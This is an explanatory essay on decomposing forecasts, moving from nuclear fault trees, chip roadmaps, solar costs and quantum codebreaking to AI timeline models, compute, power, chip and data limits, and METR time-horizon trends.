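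WASH-1400 used fault trees, which start from an accident and trace backwards through everything that could cause it. The analyst multiplies the probabilities of failures that must all happen and adds those of failures that would each be enough. The sum is nearly exact when failures are rare. The study also used event trees, which start from a single failure and trace its consequences forwards. It concluded that each reactor had about a 1 in 20,000 chance of a core melt per year.

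Critics attacked the calculations, and in 1977 the NRC appointed a review group chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) judged the method sound. They could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that its margins of error were too narrow. Data on many components were poor, and some of the statistical methods were wrong.

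Some problems made reactors look too dangerous. The study made little allowance for operators improvising during an accident, and many of its uncertain figures reflected the caution of safety regulators. Other problems made reactors look too safe, especially the treatment of single events that disable several systems together. In 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama burned through cables serving many safety systems. If two pumps each have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 1 in a million. Adding a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fire that stops both pumps makes a double failure about a hundred times more likely.

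Lewis and colleagues also pointed out that nobody can prove a fault tree complete. A reactor has so many connected parts that the full diagram may contain billions of paths, and analysts have to choose which to calculate. No one had found a new path that would double the study's risk estimate, but some members of the group still had a "nagging uncertainty that something will turn up." One of the members, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever show with high confidence that a core melt was much less likely than operating experience alone had established.

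Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* drew on reviews by the electricity industry's own research institute. It agreed that the study's margins of error were too narrow, by a factor of 13, but argued that the study had probably overstated the risk by a factor of 12 and could not have understated it by more than a factor of 4.

In March 1979, about six months after the Lewis report, roughly half of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. If American reactors had accumulated 500 reactor-years of operation by then, the WASH-1400 figure implied a 2.5 per cent chance of at least one core melt. The chance would have been 0.2 per cent if the risk were 12 times lower, and about 10 per cent if it were four times higher. A single accident cannot establish the true rate, but it is evidence against the claim that the study was far too pessimistic.

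WASH-1400 was better at identifying how accidents would happen. It concluded that small leaks and human error were important sources of risk, and Lewis and colleagues later complained that regulators were paying too little attention to that finding. At Three Mile Island, a valve then stuck open and coolant escaped, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling. The study also identified a valve problem as the main contributor to the risk of a core melt in one type of reactor, and the affected plants had dealt with it by 1978. An analyst can often rank the branches of a fault tree correctly even when the total is badly wrong, because an error that affects every branch equally leaves their order unchanged.

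The NRC still uses probabilistic risk assessment. According to its description of the method, it combines calculated probabilities with engineering judgement when it regulates nuclear plants.

People are poor at noticing missing branches in a fault tree. In *Fault trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start, with branches such as a flat battery, a faulty fuel system and vandalism. The last branch covered all other problems. Participants estimated the share of failures in each branch.

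College students who saw the full tree assigned 8 per cent of failures to "all other problems". Other students saw a tree without three of the main branches, which together had accounted for 39 per cent in the full tree. This second group should have assigned about 47 per cent to "all other problems" but assigned only 14 per cent. Experienced mechanics did better, but raised the share by only about half as much as they should have.

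Fischhoff and colleagues found that splitting one branch of a fault tree into two made people think it more important, while adding detail to the tree made little difference. The people who draw up a tree can therefore change an estimate by choosing what to list separately, without changing any facts. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested several explanations for the missing-branch effect, including that people don't think of the missing causes and that they trust the tree to be complete.

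Including an "other" category doesn't fully correct for omissions, because people tend to assign it too little probability. Leaving out some of the ways an outcome could happen makes it look too unlikely, whether the outcome is a reactor accident or the solution to an engineering problem.

### Semiconductors and problems with no known solution

From the late 1990s until 2016, chipmakers jointly published the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors. It divided progress in chips into dozens of technical requirements, such as the thickness of an insulating layer or the width of a wire, and set targets for each over about fifteen years. Its tables marked a target in red when nobody knew how to meet it in mass production. A new generation of chips needed many advances together, so any one could become a bottleneck. Around 2000, so many targets only a few years away were red that engineers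 spoke of a "red brick wall".

The industry solved some of these problems. The layer that insulates a transistor's control electrode had become only a few atoms thick, and current leaked through it. In 2007 Intel began selling chips that used a hafnium-based material instead of the usual silicon dioxide. The new layer could be thicker and leak less with the same electrical effect.

Chipmakers got past another obstacle in a way the roadmap had not forecast. They make chips by projecting patterns with light, and shorter wavelengths allow finer patterns. The 2001 roadmap forecast a move from a wavelength of 193 nanometres to 157, and then to extreme ultraviolet light of about 13 nanometres before the end of the decade. Manufacturers abandoned the 157-nanometre technology and stayed at 193. They put water between the lens and the chip to sharpen the image, and later built up fine patterns in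 several exposures. Extreme ultraviolet light reached mass production only around 2019, about a decade late, but chips had continued to shrink in the meantime. Someone who had treated extreme ultraviolet light as a necessary step would have predicted a long halt.

The industry never met some of its other targets. The 2001 roadmap projected processors running at nearly 29 gigahertz by 2016, but typical speeds levelled off at around 4 gigahertz in the mid-2000s because faster chips produced too much heat. Designers instead put several processors on each chip, which helped with work that could be divided among them. The industry also planned to move to silicon wafers 450 millimetres across in the early 2010s, but dropped the plan because of its cost and kept using 300-millimetre wafers.

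The red cells therefore helped show where work was needed but predicted poorly when progress would stop, partly because publishing a list of unsolved problems encouraged companies and universities to work on them. The effect of a missed target also depended on what people wanted from the chips. Failing to reach 29 gigahertz mattered greatly for programs that had to run one step at a time, but much less for those that could use many processors.

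### Solar power and simple trends

The price of solar panels, or modules, has fallen much further than most forecasters expected. In *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018) calculated in retrospect how much different variables had contributed to the fall of about 97 per cent between 1980 and 2012. They expressed a module's cost per watt as the cost of making it, including silicon, other materials and running the factory, divided by the power it produces.

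Improved efficiency, the share of sunlight that a module turns into electricity, contributed most to the fall in the cost per watt of solar modules, but accounted for only about a quarter of it. The rest came from many sources, including cheaper silicon, thinner wafers and larger factories. The effects of these improvements multiply. If the cost of making a module halves and its power doubles, the cost per watt falls by 75 per cent, whereas either change alone would cut it by 50 per cent. A forecaster in 1980 who correctly predicted the rise in efficiency but assumed that little else would change would have missed most of the fall.

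A simpler approach is to extend the trend in total cost. Under Wright's law, a common rule, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. If that percentage is 20, ten doublings reduce the cost by 89 per cent. Another rule assumes that cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. Neither rule requires the forecaster to know where the savings will come from.

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tested these rules against expert judgement. It took surveys in which experts had predicted the future costs of six energy technologies, worked out what the two rules would have predicted from data available in the past, and compared both with actual costs in 2019. The rules' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the rules'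 middle estimates were closer to it. Even so, almost all the forecasts underestimated progress.

Comparing trends with expert judgement doesn't directly test decomposition, because experts don't necessarily divide a question into parts. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) collected 2,905 projections of the cost of solar power from large, detailed models of the energy system and the economy. On average, the models projected that costs would fall by 2.6 per cent a year between 2010 and 2020, and none projected a fall of as much as 6 per cent a year. Actual costs fell by about 15 per cent a year. Over ten years, the average projection amounts to a fall of 23 per cent, compared with an actual fall of about 80 per cent.

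Many of these models included a minimum cost for solar power or a maximum speed at which people could install it. These limits may have looked reasonable when the modellers chose them, but the industry repeatedly passed them. A trend in total cost avoids this error because it reflects every source of past savings, including those that nobody thought to list. Extrapolating it assumes, however, that new savings will replace old ones as they run out. That assumption held for solar modules but failed for processor speeds, whose long rise ended within a few years when chips became too hot. A breakdown into parts could have warned of that change, since engineers could measure heat. But the 2001 roadmap shows that even specialists who followed the parts closely could miss it.

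### Quantum computers and a falling requirement

Much of the world's encrypted communication has relied on RSA-2048, which an attacker could break by finding the two prime factors of a number 2,048 binary digits long. Ordinary computers can't do this in a practical amount of time, but a large enough quantum computer could. A forecast of when one will break RSA-2048 has two main parts: how quickly quantum computers improve, and how large a machine the task requires. Forecasters often treat the required size as fixed.

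Quantum computers are usually measured in qubits, their basic units of information. Physical qubits make frequent errors, so designers combine many of them into one reliable "logical" qubit. The number of physical qubits a calculation needs is roughly the number of logical qubits it uses multiplied by the number of physical qubits in each, plus extra qubits to prepare certain operations. Better algorithms reduce the number of logical qubits, and better error correction reduces the number of physical qubits in each.

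In 2012 Fowler and colleagues estimated that breaking RSA-2048 would take about a billion physical qubits. Gidney and Ekerå (2019), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours using 20 million noisy qubits*, reduced the estimate fiftyfold. In 2025 Gidney published a design that needs fewer than one million qubits and less than a week. He assumed the same hardware as in 2019, including an error rate of one in a thousand operations, so the improvement came entirely from better methods.

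Part of this improvement came from running a smaller machine for longer. Twenty million qubits running for eight hours provide 160 million qubit-hours, and one million running for a week provide 168 million, so the total amount of quantum computing changed much less than the size of the machine. Size is probably more important for forecasting when an attack will first be possible, because building a larger machine is harder than running a smaller one for longer. The total matters more for estimating how many messages an attacker could decrypt in a year.

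Suppose that in 2019 the best machine had 1,000 qubits of the necessary quality, and that this number doubled every 18 months. A forecaster who treated the requirement of 20 million qubits as fixed would have expected success after about 21 years. If the requirement instead kept falling twentyfold every six years, the same hardware growth would produce a large enough machine after about ten years, when the available and required numbers of qubits both reached roughly 120,000.

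The requirement can't fall at that rate forever, because the known algorithms still need more than a thousand logical qubits, each made of several physical ones. But in 2019 it could still fall a long way, and the estimates since 2012 already showed it falling.

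## Compute, power, data and money as limits

We can split a forecast of AI, like the forecast of codebreaking, into how much computing the task needs and when that much will be available. Ajeya Cotra did this in a 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy, which became the best-known AI timeline of the early 2020s. People call it the biological anchors report because its estimates of how much computing AI needs start from the computation that brains perform.

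### Biological anchors

Cotra asked in which year a developer could first afford to train a transformative model, meaning one that would transform the economy once many copies were running. According to *Grokking bioanchors*, a summary by Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, she estimated how much compute training would need with 2020 methods and how much a developer could afford in each later year. The second estimate depends on how much the developer will spend, how much compute a dollar buys, and how much algorithmic progress has reduced the compute required.

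Researchers measure training compute in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. Nobody knew how many a transformative model would need. Cotra took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation had gone into producing a brain. That question has no single answer, so she weighted six possible answers.

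| Anchor | Assumption | Middle estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about as much computation as a brain performs from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short | The model is as powerful as a brain, and each lesson takes up to 17 minutes of experience | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | The model has as many adjustable values as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
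| Neural network, medium | Each lesson takes 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long | Each lesson takes 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | Training repeats all the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | The requirement is higher than the anchors imply | – | 10% |

A "lesson" here is the experience needed to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. Cotra said its length was her largest source of uncertainty.

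For the other half, Cotra assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1 per cent of the GDP of the richest country. The price of computing would halve every two and a half years until it had fallen about a millionfold. Better algorithms would halve the amount of computing needed every two to three years. Together these gave an 8 per cent chance that transformative AI would be affordable before 2030, 47 per cent before 2050 and 78 per cent before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

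### The argument over the anchors

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that such estimates are almost useless for predicting when AI will arrive. He argued that AI systems and brains work by different methods, so there is no reason to expect them to need similar amounts of computation. He also expected researchers to find new methods that would make the calculation irrelevant well before the 2050s. His essay begins with an earlier forecast of this type from 1988, in which the roboticist Hans Moravec projected that strong AI would arrive in about 2010.

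Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agreed with most of the specific criticisms but still found the method useful for setting limits on the date. He argued that if the brute-force approach of training one enormous model with 2020 methods would work by 2052, a cleverer approach could only bring the date forward. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* adds that most of Yudkowsky's critique is aimed at assumptions that Cotra explicitly did not make. Her report also included a more cautious version of the forecast, with slower hardware progress and a lower ceiling on it, which still gave a 50 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2100, according to Cold Takes' *Replies to Ancient Tweets*.

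This reply answers the charge that Cotra expected AI to resemble a brain, but if 2052 is a soft upper limit, the report can't help anyone choose between 2030 and 2045 as dates for transformative AI. Cotra also didn't treat all her figures as upper limits. She thought the model made early dates look too likely because it left out obstacles such as regulation.

### How the forecast looks now

The choice of anchors mattered less than the argument over them suggested. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains that the highest and lowest roughly cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the result. Cotra's serious error was in the growth rates. Her assumptions implied that effective compute, the amount of computing multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, would grow about 3.6-fold a year. The blog cites a comparison by John Crox, using Epoch AI's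 data, that puts the actual figure at 10.7-fold. She was close on spending and on the price of computing, but algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, whereas she had expected it to rise by about 30 per cent.

The medium neural-network anchor is about 300 billion times the compute used for GPT-3. By a rough calculation, closing that gap from 2020 takes 21 years at 3.6-fold annual growth and 11 years at 10.7-fold. Correcting the algorithmic figure but not Cotra's other errors gives between 12 and 13 years.

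Cotra based the figure mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months. She then assumed a slower rate for transformative AI, reasoning that progress would be faster on a narrow, well-defined problem. Later research found instead that efficiency rises much faster on hard tasks, where more improvements remain to be found. Cotra wrote that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component. She also entered the rate as a single value. A wide range would have shown how heavily the date depended on it and given more weight to early arrival.

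Davidson's 2023 model has a similar structure but lets AI speed up its own development. When Crox put the newer figures into it, the median date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030. Sarma and colleagues report that compute-based forecasts now centre on the 2030s. The newer figures test only half of the decomposition. Growth in compute and efficiency can be observed every year, but nobody will know how much compute a transformative model requires until someone trains one. The new dates also assume that growth continues at about its recent pace, and each further tenfold increase in compute takes a great deal of electricity, equipment and money.

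### The largest training run possible in 2030

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, published in 2024, examined whether the compute used to train leading models could keep growing about fourfold a year, as it had been. Six more years of that growth would bring the largest training run to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030, some 10,000 times what GPT-4 used. Epoch AI estimated the largest run that each of four inputs would allow and combined the estimates by the scarcest-input rule.

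| Input | Largest run it would allow in 2030 (FLOP) | Compared with the on-trend run |
|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 0.1 to 10 times |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 0.5 to 25 times |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 0.3 to 1,000 times |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | 15 to 500 times |

Power was likely to run short first, followed by chips. The combined estimate was about 2 × 10²⁹, so the trend could just about continue to 2030. The simulation behind it used a correlation of 0.5 between growth in power supply and growth in chip production, since heavy investment in one usually comes with heavy investment in the other.

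If algorithmic efficiency triples every year from 2020 to 2030, it rises about 59,000-fold, and a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is then equivalent to one of about 10³⁴ FLOP with 2020 methods. That is a third of Cotra's medium neural-network anchor and far below her long neural-network and evolution anchors.

Latency, the most distant of the four limits, is the time signals take to pass through the chips. Developers can't start training on one batch of data until the previous batch finishes, so a nine-month run can fit only a limited number of batches. Developers would notice this limit when adding more chips no longer shortened a run. They could push it back by wiring the chips together differently or using larger batches.

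### Power

Epoch AI estimated the limit from power by comparing what an on-trend training run would need with what one company could get. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which drew about 27 megawatts (MW) including cooling and other equipment. An on-trend run in 2030 would use 5,000 times as much compute. But more efficient chips, less precise arithmetic and longer runs would cut the power needed per unit of compute 24-fold, so the run would need about 6 gigawatts (GW).

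US data centre capacity could grow from 40 to 90 GW by 2030, with 30 GW going to AI and 60 GW to other uses. If the best-supplied company had a third of the AI capacity and put 80 per cent of its share into one training run, the run could use 8 GW across several sites, only slightly more than the 6 GW it would need.

The 80 per cent assumption is weak. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training*, written with the electricity industry's research institute, found that AI's power was split roughly equally between training, experiments and running finished models. If the same company used a third of its power for training, it would have 3.3 GW, about half of what the run requires. A company could still move power into training for a few months, but this would leave less for its customers and researchers. The same paper estimated US capacity for AI at about 5 GW, and Epoch AI expected the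 largest single training runs of 2030 to draw between 4 and 16 GW.

Money alone can't quickly close a gap in power supply. Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 the equipment to power a training run would cost about 40 per cent as much as the chips, which is affordable for a company that can buy the chips. Gas and solar plants take under two years to build. But a new transmission line in the United States typically takes about ten years, and power plants have recently waited five years to connect to the grid.

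Bigger data centres also take longer to build. xAI built Colossus, which needs about 300 MW, in 122 days. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a typical build time of one to three years for a site of more than 1 GW, and four to five years for Meta's planned Hyperion. A company that wants to quadruple its compute every year must order 16 times its present capacity if construction takes two years, and about 1,000 times if it takes five. Few boards would approve the larger order without strong evidence that earlier investments had paid off.

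Local opposition can add to the delay. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted against annexing the site of a large data centre called Project Blue, and in October Microsoft dropped a site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, after residents objected. Project Blue's developers then pursued a revised plan outside the city, and Microsoft looked for another site. Such refusals delay capacity but do not necessarily reduce the total, so counts of cancelled projects can overstate the loss if they include projects that moved. Local opposition would become a bottleneck if so many places refused that developers ran out of sites with spare power.

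As of mid-2026, power had not stopped the largest data centres from growing. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a running collection of its findings, reports that the record for computing capacity at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. The earliest sign of a power limit would be delayed connection dates, with sites still waiting for electricity after their buildings are finished and their chips delivered.

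### Chips and memory

If training compute keeps growing on trend, a run in 2030 would need the equivalent of almost 20 million H100s. Epoch AI's 2024 study assumed that one laboratory could get about a fifth of the world's supply, so world production would have to reach about 100 million. The scarcest parts of production were packaging, which joins processors to memory, and the high-bandwidth memory itself. Etching the chips was a smaller obstacle, since Nvidia's H100s needed only about 5 per cent of the capacity of the relevant production lines at TSMC, which makes and packages them.

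Memory makers had already sold almost all their high-bandwidth memory until 2026, and much of the growth in supply came from converting lines that made ordinary memory. In October 2025 SK Hynix, the leading producer, said it had also sold everything it would make in 2026.

Supply has nevertheless grown about as fast as the study assumed. It projected that production would rise by 30 to 100 per cent a year and that each year's new chips would be 44 per cent more powerful than the last year's, which together imply that total computing power would grow 1.9- to 2.9-fold a year. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom alone shipped Google TPU chips equivalent to 2 million H100s, as many as the highest forecast for Nvidia's H100 shipments in all of 2024.

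If a developer's training compute quadruples each year while the world's supply grows 2.5-fold, its share of the supply must rise by 60 per cent a year. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI compute in 2025. Starting from 25 per cent, they would need all of it after three years. They could delay this a little by training for longer or by devoting more of their compute to training. After that, the largest runs could grow no faster than the supply of chips.

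Customers are competing for the same chips. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that demand for AI output appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. In November it estimated that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power had grown 2.6-fold, so better use of existing chips is easing some of the shortage. If chips are the binding limit, their rental price should rise or hold steady even as newer chips appear, and laboratories should ration their customers or shrink their experiments.

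### Human text and synthetic data

If models were trained on text alone, data would be a tighter limit than chips. The largest known training sets in 2024 held about 15 trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion, about 30 times as many. Training uses compute most efficiently when model size grows in proportion to data, so 30 times the data requires a model 30 times larger and about 900 times the compute. That would allow a training run of up to 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, less than half the size that the current trend implies for 2030.

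Images and video might triple the supply of training data, but it is unclear how much they would help a model to reason. For this reason, Epoch AI gave data the widest range of its four limits. It left synthetic data, which AI systems generate, out of the estimate.

Synthetic data works best where checking an answer is easier than producing one. A developer can have a model write a thousand programs, run them all and keep those that pass the tests. Epoch AI roughly calculates that generating enough good data this way would take about as much compute as the training itself. Making up for a shortage of human text would then double the compute a run needs, which is a modest delay of six months if compute grows fourfold a year. The shortage could be much more serious in subjects such as strategy or literary judgement, where checking is unreliable and a model trained on its own output may get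 worse.

Researchers still disagree about which of these cases is typical. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites several works in which a lack of high-quality data limits AI's abilities, and one arguing that most algorithmic progress lets developers get more out of the same data. If that argument is right, the limit eases as methods improve. Comparing subjects could help settle this. If data is running short, larger models should keep improving at mathematics and programming while their gains shrink in subjects where answers can't be checked automatically.

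### Money

Epoch AI's 2024 study covered what was technically possible, but not whether anyone would pay for it. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports that, if the trends Epoch AI published in April 2025 continue, the leading AI supercomputer in June 2030 would contain 2 million chips and cost $200 billion. Cotra thought that no one would spend more than 1 per cent of GDP on a training run. For the United States today that is about $300 billion, so this single machine would cost about two-thirds of her ceiling.

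Spending has kept pace so far. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic had spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending was growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. If the fourfold growth continued, Anthropic would be spending $160 billion a year by late 2027 and $640 billion by late 2028, which is about 2 per cent of American output. This growth has to slow within a few years unless AI makes the economy much larger.

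Employers worldwide pay workers about $60 trillion a year, and Epoch AI argues that AI able to replace even part of that labour would justify trillions of dollars in investment. But investors have to pay before they know whether such AI will work. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) concluded that growth in compute, data, power and investment could all continue to 2030, and listed a change in investors' mood among the most likely reasons they might not. The main indicator is how revenue compares with capital spending. A company can spend more than it earns as long as its revenue grows about as fast as its spending. Money has become the limit if revenue growth falls well behind for several quarters and companies cut their orders.

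Any of these shortages would eventually slow the growth of the largest training run, so a slowdown alone can't identify the cause. Prices and idle equipment are more informative. When power is short, chips sit in storage and sites with a grid connection sell at a premium. When chips are short, connected sites stand empty. When money is short, companies cancel orders for both and prices fall. Developers short of useful data would have enough chips, power and money but would use them for something other than a larger training run. They might also do this when no input is scarce, because experiments or serving customers had become a better use of the compute.

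### What a compute slowdown would delay

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how much slower growth in compute would delay progress. They measured progress by time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

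Y is the time horizon, A is algorithmic efficiency, C is training compute and E is experiment compute. In the first equation, the time horizon depends on effective training compute. In the second, experiments improve the algorithms, and β reflects how much harder improvements become to find as algorithms get better. Compute therefore contributes through both larger models and more experiments. If both uses grow together and the function F is a power law, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute.

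For example, suppose a company's compute growth fell from fourfold a year to 2.5-fold, the recent growth rate of chip sales. A time horizon that had been doubling every seven months would then double every ten and a half months.

Whitfill and his co-authors reconstructed OpenAI's research spending on compute from 2018 to 2025 and combined it with the company's projection to 2030. In that projection, spending growth stays near its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. AI would reach a 50 per cent success rate on month-long tasks in 2029 if the old trend continued, but in 2033 with the slowdown. For an 80 per cent success rate on the same tasks, the delay is seven years.

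A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the progress towards them happens after it begins. If the doubling time rises from 7 months to 14, a milestone two doublings away arrives 14 months late and one eight doublings away arrives 56 months late.

As a check, the researchers compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same algorithms. A power law fitted well over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but there were signs of levelling off at the highest levels of compute. When the researchers allowed for this, the delays grew, and the milestone for week-long tasks slipped by seven years instead of two. When they added human researchers to the second equation, halving compute growth cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45 per cent instead of 50.

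These results are weaker evidence that compute drives the trend than they appear. OpenAI's compute and its models' time horizons both grew exponentially at almost the same rate, but any two exponentially growing quantities are proportional in this sense, whether or not one causes the other. Testing whether compute is the cause requires a period in which its growth changes. The two trends may already have diverged, since Astral Codex Ten notes that time horizons began to lengthen faster around 2024, when developers started giving models more compute to work through each problem. The forecast assumes a steady trend since 2019 and excludes this use of compute.

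The model also assumes that AI researchers cannot speed up progress without more compute, so Whitfill and colleagues say their forecast holds only until they do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time-horizon measure, predicts that limits on compute will slow the trend somewhat, though more investment in algorithms will make up part of the loss. It also predicts that AI will automate a substantial part of AI research once time horizons reach tens of hours. On the old trend, they reach that length before 2028, when OpenAI's projected slowdown starts.

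## From task length to automated AI research

The 2025 paper that introduced time horizons extrapolated the trend and estimated that within five years AI would be able to do many software tasks that take a person a month. The best models of early 2026 were still limited to much shorter tasks. Forecasters can now compare AI's performance on timed test tasks with how much research it does inside the companies that build it, and so far it looks considerably more capable on the tests.

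### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, published that paper and has kept measuring new models since. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a collection of over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of them as fast as they can and averages their successful times to get each task's length. For some tasks it has no reliable times and relies on experts' estimates. It then runs an AI system on every task six times, checks for cheating and fits a curve relating the chance of success to the length of the task. The curve can be written as:

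P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^k)

Here t is the length of the task, H is the 50 per cent time horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80 per cent horizon is the shorter length at which the same curve gives an 80 per cent chance of success.

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50 per cent horizon of about 12 hours and an 80 per cent horizon of 70 minutes. Those figures imply that k is about 0.6. If the curve held at very high reliability, the 99 per cent horizon would be about 20 seconds. METR doesn't report a 99 per cent figure, because measuring it would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

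A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, and AI usually finishes the ones it can do several times faster. The human times come from people new to the project, so someone who knows the code might finish a "two-hour task" much sooner. A two-hour horizon means even odds on average across two-hour tasks, not on each one. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

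### Competing doubling times

The trend looks faster when it covers only recent models. In January 2026, METR (2026) published revised estimates, called Time Horizon 1.1, in which horizons doubled every 196 days across all models since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Over a year, a 196-day doubling time multiplies the horizon by 3.6 and an 89-day one by 17. METR corrected a curve-fitting error that March. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which drew on METR's data file in October, gives a doubling time of about 129 days, with a range of 104 to 158.

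One explanation for the faster recent trend is that companies began using much more compute for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. If reinforcement learning took 1 per cent of training compute at first, a company could expand it fiftyfold just by moving chips from other training. Once it takes half, it can't grow much faster than total compute. *METR Time Horizons* therefore argues that the trend should slow in 2026 or 2027.

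In May 2026, when METR published its result for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks. To estimate the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs many tasks that the model fails, and the best models now fail few. With a curve as flat as Claude Opus 4.6's, raising the success rate on 16-hour tasks from 50 to 60 per cent would roughly double the estimated horizon. If there were ten such tasks, one more success would raise the rate that much.

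*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next round of tests in November. The new suite includes tasks that are more open-ended and tasks that would take people far longer. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that required judgement than at coding. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

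### From 12 hours to years of work

To extend the trend from Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon in February 2026, we have to choose a horizon that would be long enough to automate AI research. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 forecast, Kokotajlo was unsure whether month-long tasks at 80 per cent success would be enough or whether the threshold might be a hundred years. Counting 167 working hours in a month and 2,000 in a year, we need log₂(167/12), or 3.8, doublings to reach a month of work, 7.4 to reach a year and 14.0 to reach a century.

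| Length of task at 50% success | Doubling every 89 days | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of work | January 2027 | May 2027 | April 2028 |
| One year | November 2027 | July 2028 | May 2030 |
| One hundred years | July 2029 | October 2030 | April 2034 |

If research needs 80 per cent reliability, the starting point is 70 minutes instead of 12 hours. That adds 3.4 doublings to every entry, which is ten months at the fastest rate and two years at the slowest.

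The table assumes that the doubling time stays constant. The AI Futures Project expects it to shrink, because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, and a horizon that grows exponentially never becomes infinite. Suppose the doubling time starts at four months and each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. The horizon then reaches century-long tasks in 2028 instead of 2030, and becomes infinite in mid-2029. If each doubling takes 10 per cent longer instead, the horizon reaches century-long tasks in 2035. The measurements so far can't distinguish reliably between these cases.

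### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model, introduced earlier for its milestones, puts this extrapolation inside a larger simulation with three stages.

**Automating coding.** The model extends the time-horizon trend to the task length that its authors guess is enough for an automated coder. It adjusts the trend for slower growth in compute and staff, for AI's own contribution to research, and for doublings possibly getting easier or harder. In the model, the share of coding tasks AI can do follows an S-shaped curve as AI improves.

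**Automating research taste.** Taste means judgement about which experiments to run and what to learn from them. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable, whereas better coding lets a company set up its experiments faster. In the model, the median researcher has a taste of 1 and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has a taste of 3.7, so the second makes 3.7 times as much progress from the same experiments. The stage ends when AI matches the best human researcher and can do all AI research without people.

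AI then speeds up its own improvement. In some simulated runs it reaches superintelligence within months, while in others the acceleration fades and further progress has to wait for more compute.

The fastest runs usually depend on taste improving quickly enough to sustain the acceleration alone. With compute and coding held fixed, the model's rule for algorithmic efficiency, A, is:

dA/dt ∝ T × A^(1−β)

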